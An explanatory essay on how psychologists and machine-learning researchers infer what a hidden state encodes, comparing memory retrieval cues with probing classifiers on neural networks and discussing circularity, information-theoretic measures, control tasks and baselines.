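# How to infer what a hidden state encodes from cues and probes without reasoning in a circle

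## Reading hidden contents from cues and probes, and why it can be circular

A hidden state is an internal condition that nobody can read directly. Examples include what an experience leaves behind in a person's memory and the numbers inside a neural network as it processes a sentence. Anyone with access to the network can print those numbers, but can't tell just by looking at them whether they encode that the sentence is in the past tense. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers therefore test how well some piece of information can be recovered from the state, and infer from the result what the state contained. The two literatures developed largely separately, but they share this form of reasoning, and the same objection applies to both, that researchers infer the state's contents from the test result and then use those contents to explain the same result.

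### The two cases

Memory experiments usually have an encoding phase, in which people take in some material, and a retrieval phase, in which they try to remember it (Crump, 2021, *Memory II*). For example, Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, showed students lists of 24 words in capitals, some with a second word beside them, such as "train" next to BLACK. At the test, some students got a sheet with only numbered lines, while others got a sheet of prompts, such as "train" or "white", to help them recall the capitalised words. Such a prompt is called a retrieval cue. The memory trace is whatever the studying left behind that makes later recall possible. In their encyclopedia entry *Retrieval Processes in Memory*, Roediger and Meade note that traces certainly have a physical basis in the nervous system, but that cognitive psychologists use the term as an abstraction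 for the difference between a person's cognitive system before and after an experience. Researchers in these experiments count the words people write down, without measuring the trace itself.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. To find out whether the activations carry some property of the input, researchers train a second, usually small model, called a probe, to predict the property from them. In an example from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original network classifies the sentiment of a text, and the probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech. The researcher runs sentences through the network, saves the activations at one layer and pairs them with the correct labels. The researcher then trains the probe on some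 of these pairs, leaving the original network unchanged, and scores it on the rest, because a probe can get its training pairs right simply by memorising them.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe adds at least one nonlinear step before the threshold, which lets it detect properties that depend on combinations of activations. For example, if a property holds exactly when one of two activations is high and the other is low, a small nonlinear probe can recover it from that pair but no linear probe can. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe recovers it better than a stated baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

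Encoding conditions are everything that shapes the hidden state before the test. For the student, they include the word next to BLACK and the instructions, and for the network, they are its training data.

### The encoding specificity principle

In memory research, the encoding specificity principle is that a cue helps a person recall something only if the person stored the cue's relation to that thing when taking it in. Roediger, Schacter and Craik (2026), in *Endel Tulving*, list the principle among the concepts that Tulving, a psychologist, introduced between 1957 and 1975. Thomson and Tulving put it more strongly, writing that a cue helps "if, and only if" the relation was stored. On this view, "white" cannot help a student recall BLACK if the student took it in purely as part of train-BLACK, even though "white" may be the first word that BLACK usually brings to mind. They contrasted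 the principle with what they called the associative continuity hypothesis, under which a strong old link between two words is enough to make one a good cue for the other, whatever happened during study.

People often use the same name for a looser idea, that recall improves as the conditions of study and test match more closely. Fowler (2011), in *Discrimination Problems in Context-Dependent Memory*, distinguishes the strict principle, which concerns whether a cue can work at all, from this match principle, which concerns how well it works. Poirier and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, also warn that many people equate the two. Thomson himself shifted from the strict principle to the looser one in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), a short memoir of the 1970 paper, where he described a cue's effectiveness as varying directly with the extent of the match.

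### The objection, and three complaints inside it

Set out as steps, the suspect reasoning goes like this.

1. The cue "white" brings back BLACK, so the trace contained the link between them.
2. With another person "white" fails, so that person's trace lacked the link.
3. "White" worked for one person and failed for the other because one trace contained the link and the other did not.

Nothing enters at step 3 that did not come from steps 1 and 2.

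Researchers who use probes take the same steps, and Belinkov quotes several examples. Conneau and colleagues (2018) took a probe's success to mean that the network "is storing readable tense information". Hupkes and colleagues (2018) read low accuracy as a sign that the information was absent from the hidden state. They also took good probe scores as evidence of how the original network does its own task, which is step 3. Adi and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that a property no classifier can recover is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that studies like these flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information present in activations. It cautions that drawing conclusions from the presence of this information still requires care.

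Critics call all of this circular, but the word covers complaints of very different weight.

Sometimes step 1 is only an operational definition, a rule that ties a word to the outcome of a procedure. A researcher may decide to say that a trace contains a link whenever the cue works under stated conditions, or that a layer encodes tense whenever a linear probe beats the baseline. This is harmless as long as the definition is stated, because readers can then see that "the layer encodes tense" means only that the probe beat the baseline. Belinkov observes that the probing literature often uses terms such as quality, readability and usability without defining them precisely. Readers then cannot tell whether a claim about what a network encodes restates an accuracy figure or makes a further claim that the figure would have to support.

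If we define "the trace contained the link" to mean that the cue worked, we can't also use it to explain why the cue worked. "The cue worked because the trace contained the link" would then mean only that the cue worked because it worked. This fault is easy to miss because the sentence is true, but the sentence doesn't explain why "white" helped one student and not another, and it gives us no basis for predicting what will happen with a third.

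The most serious complaint is that no result could contradict the principle. Suppose a student studies BLACK alone, and the cue "white" later helps the student recall it. This seems to be a counterexample, since nobody showed the student "white" during study. A defender can reply that the student must have thought of "white" while studying. That may well be true, and Thomson and Tulving allow for it, since they hold that a person's past associations matter insofar as they affect how the person encodes the word. But their experiments did not separately record what students thought of during study. If a defender can conclude that the student thought of an unstudied cue whenever it works, and did not think of it whenever it fails, then no pattern of recall can support the principle, because every pattern would fit it.

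An empty explanation and an untestable principle are easy to confuse. Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory*, a page for students, describes the theory as hard to disprove, because failed recall might mean either that the person never stored the information or that the right cue was missing, and calls this a circular argument. This is a real difficulty with testing the theory, but leaving both possibilities open isn't circular, because it doesn't yet explain why recall failed.

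The looser match principle is more incomplete than circular. In 2002 the psychologist James Nairne called encoding specificity a myth because, Goh reports, he thought nobody could derive unequivocal predictions from the match between study and test. Fowler explains that a closer match can improve recall, leave it unchanged or harm it, depending on how many other memories the cue also fits. Researchers can make definite predictions if they also count these competing memories, and Fowler builds a mathematical model that generates some.

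The people who argued over the strict version in the 1960s and 1970s generally did not treat it as empty. Thomson recalled that he designed the 1970 experiments to show that Tulving, his supervisor, was wrong, and avoided him for three months while running them. The data supported Tulving. Colleagues first disputed the results and the theory fiercely, and afterwards called both obvious and trite. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier paper by Tulving and Shirley Osler had called several conclusions trivial while also objecting vehemently. The two reactions were probably to different readings of the theory. People can dispute the claim that a strong old association gives no help, whereas it is close to a definition to say that cues work when they fit what a person stored.

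### Why inferring an unseen cause is not the fault

The obvious defence is that scientists routinely infer things they cannot see from their effects. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The irregularities were his evidence for the planet, which in turn explained them. His inference could be tested because he also predicted where the planet would be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later used the same reasoning to infer another planet, which came to be called Vulcan, from the orbit of Mercury, but nobody ever found it because it does not exist.

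The defence is sound within limits. An unobserved trace is no more suspect than an unobserved planet. The reasoning fails only when we infer the content from a single result, then use that content to explain the same result, and the content has no other consequence that anyone could check.

A simple design from Roediger and Meade separates the evidence for what people stored from the result it helps explain. Two groups study the same words, drawn from categories such as birds and furniture, in the same way. One group gets a blank sheet and recalls, say, 40 percent. The other gets the category names and recalls many more. The second group's score is evidence that people had stored more than 40 percent, and it helps explain a different result, the first group's failure to recall the rest. The argument assumes that the groups were alike until the test. It also needs some assurance that the second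 group was not just guessing birds, so experimenters prefer "crow" to "robin", which is easier to guess. Either assumption could be false, but neither restates the conclusion.

Even when the reasoning is not circular, a single successful cue does not show what was stored. Olson (1975), in the dissertation *Encoding Specificity*, gives the example of a person who studies "chair" and later recalls it when given the cue "table". Perhaps the person stored "chair" in a way that involved tables, as the encoding specificity principle requires. Or perhaps "table" simply made the person think of "chair" at the test, and the person then recognised it as a word from the list. Both explanations fit the result equally well. Olson argues that to tell them apart, the experimenter has to take some control over how people encode "chair", for instance by presenting it with "glue". Olson and Tulving agreed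 on what a fair test would need, even though the dissertation set out to show that one of the best-known findings in favour of Tulving's principle depended on the choice of word pairs.

### Conditions, state, probe and score

The order of causes explains that agreement. Encoding conditions shape the hidden state, which then combines with the cue or probe to produce the score. A score can therefore change because the state changed or because the cue or probe did.

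Belinkov writes the score of a probing study as PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*<sub>O</sub>, *D*<sub>P</sub>), where *f* is the original network, *D*<sub>O</sub> is the data it was trained on, *g* is the probe, and *D*<sub>P</sub> is the labelled data used to train and score the probe. The score depends on the network, through which *D*<sub>O</sub> has its effect, and on the test, which consists of *g* and *D*<sub>P</sub>. A high score may therefore come from activations that carry the property plainly, or from a probe that can work it out from very little. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, were motivated by the second possibility. Memory test scores likewise depend on both what a person remembers and how they respond to the test. Crump points out that if the task is to mark words as old or new, a person who always answers "old" gets every old word right without remembering any of them.

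A single score cannot separate the two routes. But researchers choose the encoding conditions, so they know them independently of the score and can use that knowledge to start telling the routes apart.

The test keeps the cue "white" fixed and varies what people study. One group studies BLACK and a list of similar words, each shown alone. The other studies the same words with another word beside each, such as "train" beside BLACK. At the test, half of each group gets "white" and the corresponding cues for the other words, and half gets no cues. The gain from cueing is the number of words recalled with cues minus the number recalled without them. Subtracting is necessary because the extra words might make the whole list harder or easier to remember, even without cues. If old associations are enough, the gain should be about the same in both groups. If the encoding specificity principle is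 right, and "train" kept people from thinking of "white", the gain should vanish in the group that saw "train". Everyone who is cued gets the same cues, so a difference in gain between the groups has to come from what happened during study. The meanings of "trace" and "cue" don't determine in advance whether the gains will differ.

The same plan applies to networks. A researcher trains two networks on data that differ in whether a property is useful for the task, then fits the same kind of probe to each, using the same procedure and the same labelled sentences. The property should be decodable only from the network for which it was useful. This prediction can also fail. Belinkov describes work with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which probes could recover a property that had not helped the network in its original task.

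All this holds only if the researcher does not use the recall score to decide whether the encoding conditions worked. Thomson and Tulving faced this difficulty in their first experiment. The critical result fell between the two predictions, and they suggested that some students might have ignored the weak cue words, such as "train". The guess was reasonable, and they followed it with a stricter experiment. On its own, though, it is as circular as saying "the student must have thought of it". Supporting the guess requires a manipulation check, which is evidence, separate from the recall scores, that the change in study conditions altered the trace as intended. An experimenter could have students say aloud what comes to mind as they study each word. Before looking at anyone's recall, the experimenter could then use those reports to identify which students had thought of "white".

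## What a probe's success does and does not show

A cue may succeed because it makes the person think of the word at the test, and the person then recognises it from the list, as Olson's example of "table" and "chair" showed. "White" could bring back BLACK in the same way. In 1970 the psychologist Harry Bahrick built this idea into a two-phase model of cued recall, and psychologists now call such accounts generate-and-recognise theories. On this account, the trace only has to let the student recognise BLACK as a studied word, because the link with "white" comes from the student's general knowledge of English.

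In its simplest form, the account predicts cued recall from two other quantities:

P(recall with the cue) = P(the cue brings the word to mind) × P(the student recognises the word)

Experimenters can estimate both without looking at the cued recall scores. They give "white" to people who never studied the list and ask what it makes them think of. They also show the list's words, mixed with new ones, to people who did study it, and ask which were on the list. Suppose half of the people who never saw the list think of "black", and four-fifths of those who studied it recognise BLACK. On this account, 40 percent of students will recall BLACK when they see "white", even if none of them stored a link. A score of 40 percent is therefore no evidence of a link, but 65 percent would be if the experimenters had allowed for students who run through several candidates before choosing one.

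Some students also guess, writing down words they don't recognise. To detect this, an experimenter can add cues whose usual partners were not on the list, such as "hot" when nobody studied COLD. If students write the usual partner for 10 percent of these cues, blind guesses could make up a similar share of their correct answers. Subtracting that share removes the blind guesses but keeps the words that students generated from the cue and then recognised, so the experimenter still needs the prediction above.

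### Three candidates for the credit

Probes face a similar problem. A probe might read a network's activations for "love" in "love is blind" and correctly label the word a noun. The network may have computed that "love" is a noun here and stored the result in its hidden state. Or the activations may just preserve the input, from which an English speaker could work out the answer. Or the probe may have learned from its own labelled examples that "love" is often a noun, and use the activations only to identify the word.

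A probe can succeed for more than one reason at once. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers.

### Why the input already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the case for the input in its most general form. Let *T* be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and *R* the activations. The entropy of *T* is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

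*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*t*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a property that never varies has none. The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and can draw every possible inference from them. The mutual information between the two is the reduction in uncertainty:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

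Processing cannot increase mutual information. If a network computes its activations *f*(*S*) from a sentence *S*, then *I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*), because anyone who has the sentence could run the same computation. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could also recover the sentence from its activations, so the two contain the same amount of information about *T*.

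Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They assume that BERT gives every sentence different activations. They consider this a mild assumption because there are far more possible activations than sentences, though they ignore the limited precision of a computer's numbers. If the assumption holds, we know before training any probe that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information cannot show that a network has learned any grammar.

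### Two bits and their parity

Mutual information doesn't measure whether a linear probe can read a property from a hidden state. Suppose a state stores two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property of interest is their parity (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine the parity, so the state has one bit of information about it, the most possible. But a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. The table shows the results for weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

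| First bit | Second bit | Parity | Weighted sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (right) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 (wrong) |

No other choice of weights and threshold does better. Call the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the threshold θ, and let the probe answer 1 when the weighted sum exceeds θ. The first row requires θ to be at least 0. The middle rows require *w*<sub>1</sub> > θ and *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ. But the last row requires *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> to be no greater than θ. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

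A probe with a small hidden layer gives the correct parity for all four combinations of the two bits. The probe may have computed the parity itself from the two bits in the state, so its success does not show that the network had computed it.

### Usable information and description length

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes account of who is doing the reading. They start by fixing a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* given *X* is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

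*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *f*[*x*](*y*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true value *y* after seeing *x*. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the family may only approach.) Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction the family can make without seeing *x*:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

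If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of predictors, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

The same thing happens with the two bits. For linear probes that output probabilities (logistic regression), the usable information about parity is zero, since the best such probe gives every case a probability of one half. A probe with more extreme probabilities could classify three of the four cases correctly, but its higher loss on the fourth would outweigh its lower loss on the others. If a later layer also stores the product of the bits, a linear probe can get every case right, because the parity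 equals the first bit plus the second minus twice the product. Mutual information stays at one bit, while usable information rises from zero to one bit. Researchers still use this measure, for example to compare networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead let the probe be complicated but include its complexity in their measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, she needs about −Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>) bits, where *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the full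 description length must also include the bits needed to convey it.

Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways. The variational code adds the cost of describing the probe's weights:

*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here θ stands for the weights, α is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β has moved from α.

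The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of *t*<sub>1</sub> labels without a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations in block *i* + 1)

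The probe *p*<sub>i</sub> has trained only on blocks 1 to *i*. The code for a property is therefore short if the probe can learn it from a few examples and long if the probe has to learn it word by word, even if the probe's final accuracy is excellent.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by assigning each word in the vocabulary a single random tag, with common tags assigned more often, as in English. If "cat" gets the adverb tag, every "cat" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these tags during its own training, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word from the activations and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

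They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. This task involves pairs of words, so they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
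| Part of speech | One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Linear and nonlinear probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the large nonlinear probe can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain parts of speech as such. It is not evidence that they don't, since the control shows only that the probe could have memorised the tags, and it may have succeeded on the real task in some other way. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

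High selectivity is also not enough to show that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the property. Hewitt and Liang found a selectivity of 20.6 for a linear probe on a version of ELMo with untrained layers, which had learned nothing about language. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in their November 2026 survey of the field when they take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property.

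Critics have also questioned what the control measures. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any new word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the labels out of the network. The method scored 74.48 percent on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the study, while the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control tags were random, but the activations still identified the words, so the control score did not come from the probe alone.

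Description length deals with part of this problem. Voita and Titov ran the same part-of-speech tasks with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's layer of word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but its online code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the next layer up, the code took 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. They also let training remove unneeded units from the probe's hidden layers, which began with 1,000 units each. The probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units, and the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Of ten probe designs they tried on the word vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

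### Untrained networks, surface features and new words

To test whether the network's training made any difference, which a control task does not show, researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). According to Hewitt and Liang, the probe identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained network gave clearly better accuracy only when the probe had less data to learn from.

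Hewitt and Liang found much the same with ELMo. Their linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3 percent on the untrained layers, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 percent on the two trained ones. Even random layers preserve much of the information about which word they received, and in English the word usually determines the part of speech. The untrained layers did worse on grammatical dependencies, where the probe has to relate words to each other, scoring 79.9 percent compared with 89.7 and 84.5.

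This comparison rules out the explanation that any network with the same architecture would have done as well, but its meaning depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so their comparison tests what those layers learned about context. Description length again separates the networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov's probe for parts of speech was 97.8 percent accurate on the first trained layer and 95.7 percent accurate on its random counterpart, but the online code was about 50 percent longer for the random layer (294 kilobits against 192).

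The most direct way to check whether the input alone explains a probe's success is to train a classifier without the network's activations. It might use word counts, sentence length, letter sequences, or word vectors that ignore context. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network computed the property being probed. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Knowing the fastText vector reduced the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and knowing BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, which should be impossible because BERT's activations also identify the word. This probably happened because the probes were imperfect and had limited data.

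A surface classifier can rule out only the features it was given. It also can't show whether a probe memorised its training examples, but researchers can check this by testing the probe on words that were not in its training data. A memorised list of words and tags doesn't help with new words, and on a control task the probe can do no better than chance with them. Success on new words therefore rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network had already classified the words, because the probe may have learned its own rules, for instance that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs.

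Researchers still use these controls and have adapted them to new questions. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's random tags almost unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning would help a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

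*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of held-out vocabulary to whole situations. It probes for features of a story that affect blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. The constructed stories fall into eight types, and each probe is trained on seven and tested on the eighth. With a random split, a probe could have done well by recognising the plot.

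### Two studies from August 2026

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how hard it can be to use these controls properly. Braun tests whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which would inflate its score, by training a linear probe to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model should not have seen. Because the two sets may also differ in topic or style, Braun requires both a run with random labels, to catch leaks in the procedure, and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences. On WikiMIA, a widely used test set that separates older from newer Wikipedia text, the surface classifier alone reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so chance is 0.5 whatever their sizes.) Braun's method gives no verdict on such a set.

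Braun found that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's does not work as a test. In simulations with nothing to detect, the subtraction gave a false positive 3 percent of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99 percent when it had 1,200. With more features and the same amount of data, the surface classifier became less accurate, which made the probe look better.

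Braun's replacement looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that any constant baseline cancels out. It then subtracts the pattern from a placebo comparison, in which the probe separates two groups of reference questions. The statistic is

*T* = Σ *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> (*BA*<sub>ℓ</sub> − *BA*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>placebo</sup>), with Σ *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> = 0

where *BA*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the balanced accuracy at layer ℓ and *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the weight on that layer.

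The best test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had added randomly selected benchmark questions to its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Because the selection was random, surface features could not separate these questions from the rest (0.508 to 0.515). One of Braun's four comparisons looked significant (*p* = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies, although 50 should have left a stronger trace. The placebo pattern also depended heavily on the particular split of the reference questions. After Braun allowed for this, *p* rose to 0.0745, so the study detected no trace. The model may still have kept one, since the method looks only for linear signals of a certain size. The change in *p* shows that a baseline is itself an estimate, and that its error should be included in the final uncertainty.

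*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses a second model as the baseline. The study gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values models usually learn, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 of them and complied with most of the other 58. The study then tested how well a linear probe could predict whether the model would ask for clarification, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

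The probe used 8,192 activations and only 100 examples, so it could easily memorise its training data. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored it only on held-out examples and repeated the whole procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the lowest layer and peaked at 0.866 in the upper half of the network. From layer 16 onwards, its accuracy was higher than in every shuffled run.

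The test with shuffled labels shows that the probe found a real pattern, but the pattern could have been in the prompts. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, keeping the labels from the large model's responses. The small model had not produced those responses, yet its activations predicted the labels with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and the small model's activations reflect this too.

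A much smaller model reading the same prompts therefore achieved about three-fifths of the large model's lead over chance. The remaining 14-plus points are better evidence about the large model, but Jalal-Kamali notes that some of them may come from the large model reading the prompts in more detail. The small model is also a weaker baseline than Braun would demand, since a strong classifier trained on the text might have scored above 0.72.

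### Should probes be simple?

Many researchers prefer simple probes, usually linear ones. Hupkes and colleagues, quoted by Belinkov, worry that a more complex probe may infer features the network does not use. Another reason to prefer linear probes is that each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so the next layer could easily use a property that a linear probe can read, though it may not.

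Hewitt and Liang give an example of how a more powerful probe can mislead. Their nonlinear probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the standard label is singular. They suspect that the probe itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Their reason is that every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information:

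*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*) is the average loss of probe *q*. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a closer estimate, whereas a deliberately weak one underestimates the information in the activations. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe has just learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that contain the information. On the plural nouns, they reply that the nonlinear probe is more accurate overall, so the simpler probe is more likely to mislead. Linear probes can miss information. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the bilinear probe was 3.3 points less accurate on grammatical dependencies than the probe with one hidden layer. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, the first linear probes failed where nonlinear ones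 succeeded.

Using the best possible probe is correct if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem implies that, for a network that keeps its inputs distinct, this quantity depends only on the input. They accept this, writing that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract a property, but admit that they have no way to measure this. Anyone who wants to learn about the network therefore has to limit the probe, as usable information does, or penalize its complexity, as description length does.

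Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, try to avoid the problem by giving the probe no answers. They train the language model further, rewarding its responses at random, and measure how much it improves at arithmetic. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on what the model could already do and on the prompt. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real test questions. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. However, picking the best run requires the correct answers, so its score is a generous measure. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The method also changes the model, so it measures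 what the model could become with more training rather than what its activations contain now.

For ordinary probes, the choice of probe can determine the result. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the first layer making the word easier to identify, which helps the probe with real and random tags alike. Belinkov describes a proposal by Pimentel and others to report accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex. For the two stored bits, such a report would show that linear probes fail on parity and that a probe with a small hidden layer can recover it, so a reader could see how much of the computation was left to the probe.

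## What a probe's failure does and does not show

When a probe fails, the hidden state may lack the information, or the probe may be unable to recover it. For example, a linear probe fails on the parity of two stored bits, even though the bits determine the parity completely. Repeating the same probe can't distinguish between these explanations, but applying a different test to the same state sometimes can.

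### Words that a blank page missed

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, used the design that Roediger and Meade describe, varying the test they gave to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students in each class sat in the same room and heard the same tape of category names, each followed by one, two or four words to remember, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". A list had 12, 24 or 48 words. Nobody told the students what kind of test to expect. Afterwards, half of each class got a booklet of numbered lines, and the other half got a booklet listing the category names.

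The students who got the category names recalled more words from each of the nine kinds of list, although for one of the shortest lists the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students with blank lines recalled about 16 of these words, and students with the names recalled about 35. The students with blank lines had presumably retained many of the words they left out.

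Tulving and Pearlstone therefore distinguished available information, which the person has stored, from accessible information, which the person can recover under the present test conditions. A low score when recalling onto a blank page shows only that the words were not accessible with so few cues.

Some of the extra words could have been guesses. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest significant gain, which had 24 words in six categories. Students who were given the category names wrote 3.1 more words than the others, and 1.7 more correct ones. In published norms, the average word on this list had a 0.052 probability of being given as a response to its category, so Tulving and Pearlstone expected only 0.16 correct guesses among the 3.1 extra words. That estimate is probably too low, because a guess could match any of the four words in its category. But even four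 times as many correct guesses would explain less than half of the 1.7-word gain.

The check does not rule out that some students ran through weapons in their heads until one seemed familiar. Those students would have had something in memory about "cannon", but perhaps only enough to recognise it. Tulving and Pearlstone's conclusion that the stored information was enough to reproduce the word therefore goes a little further than their result supports.

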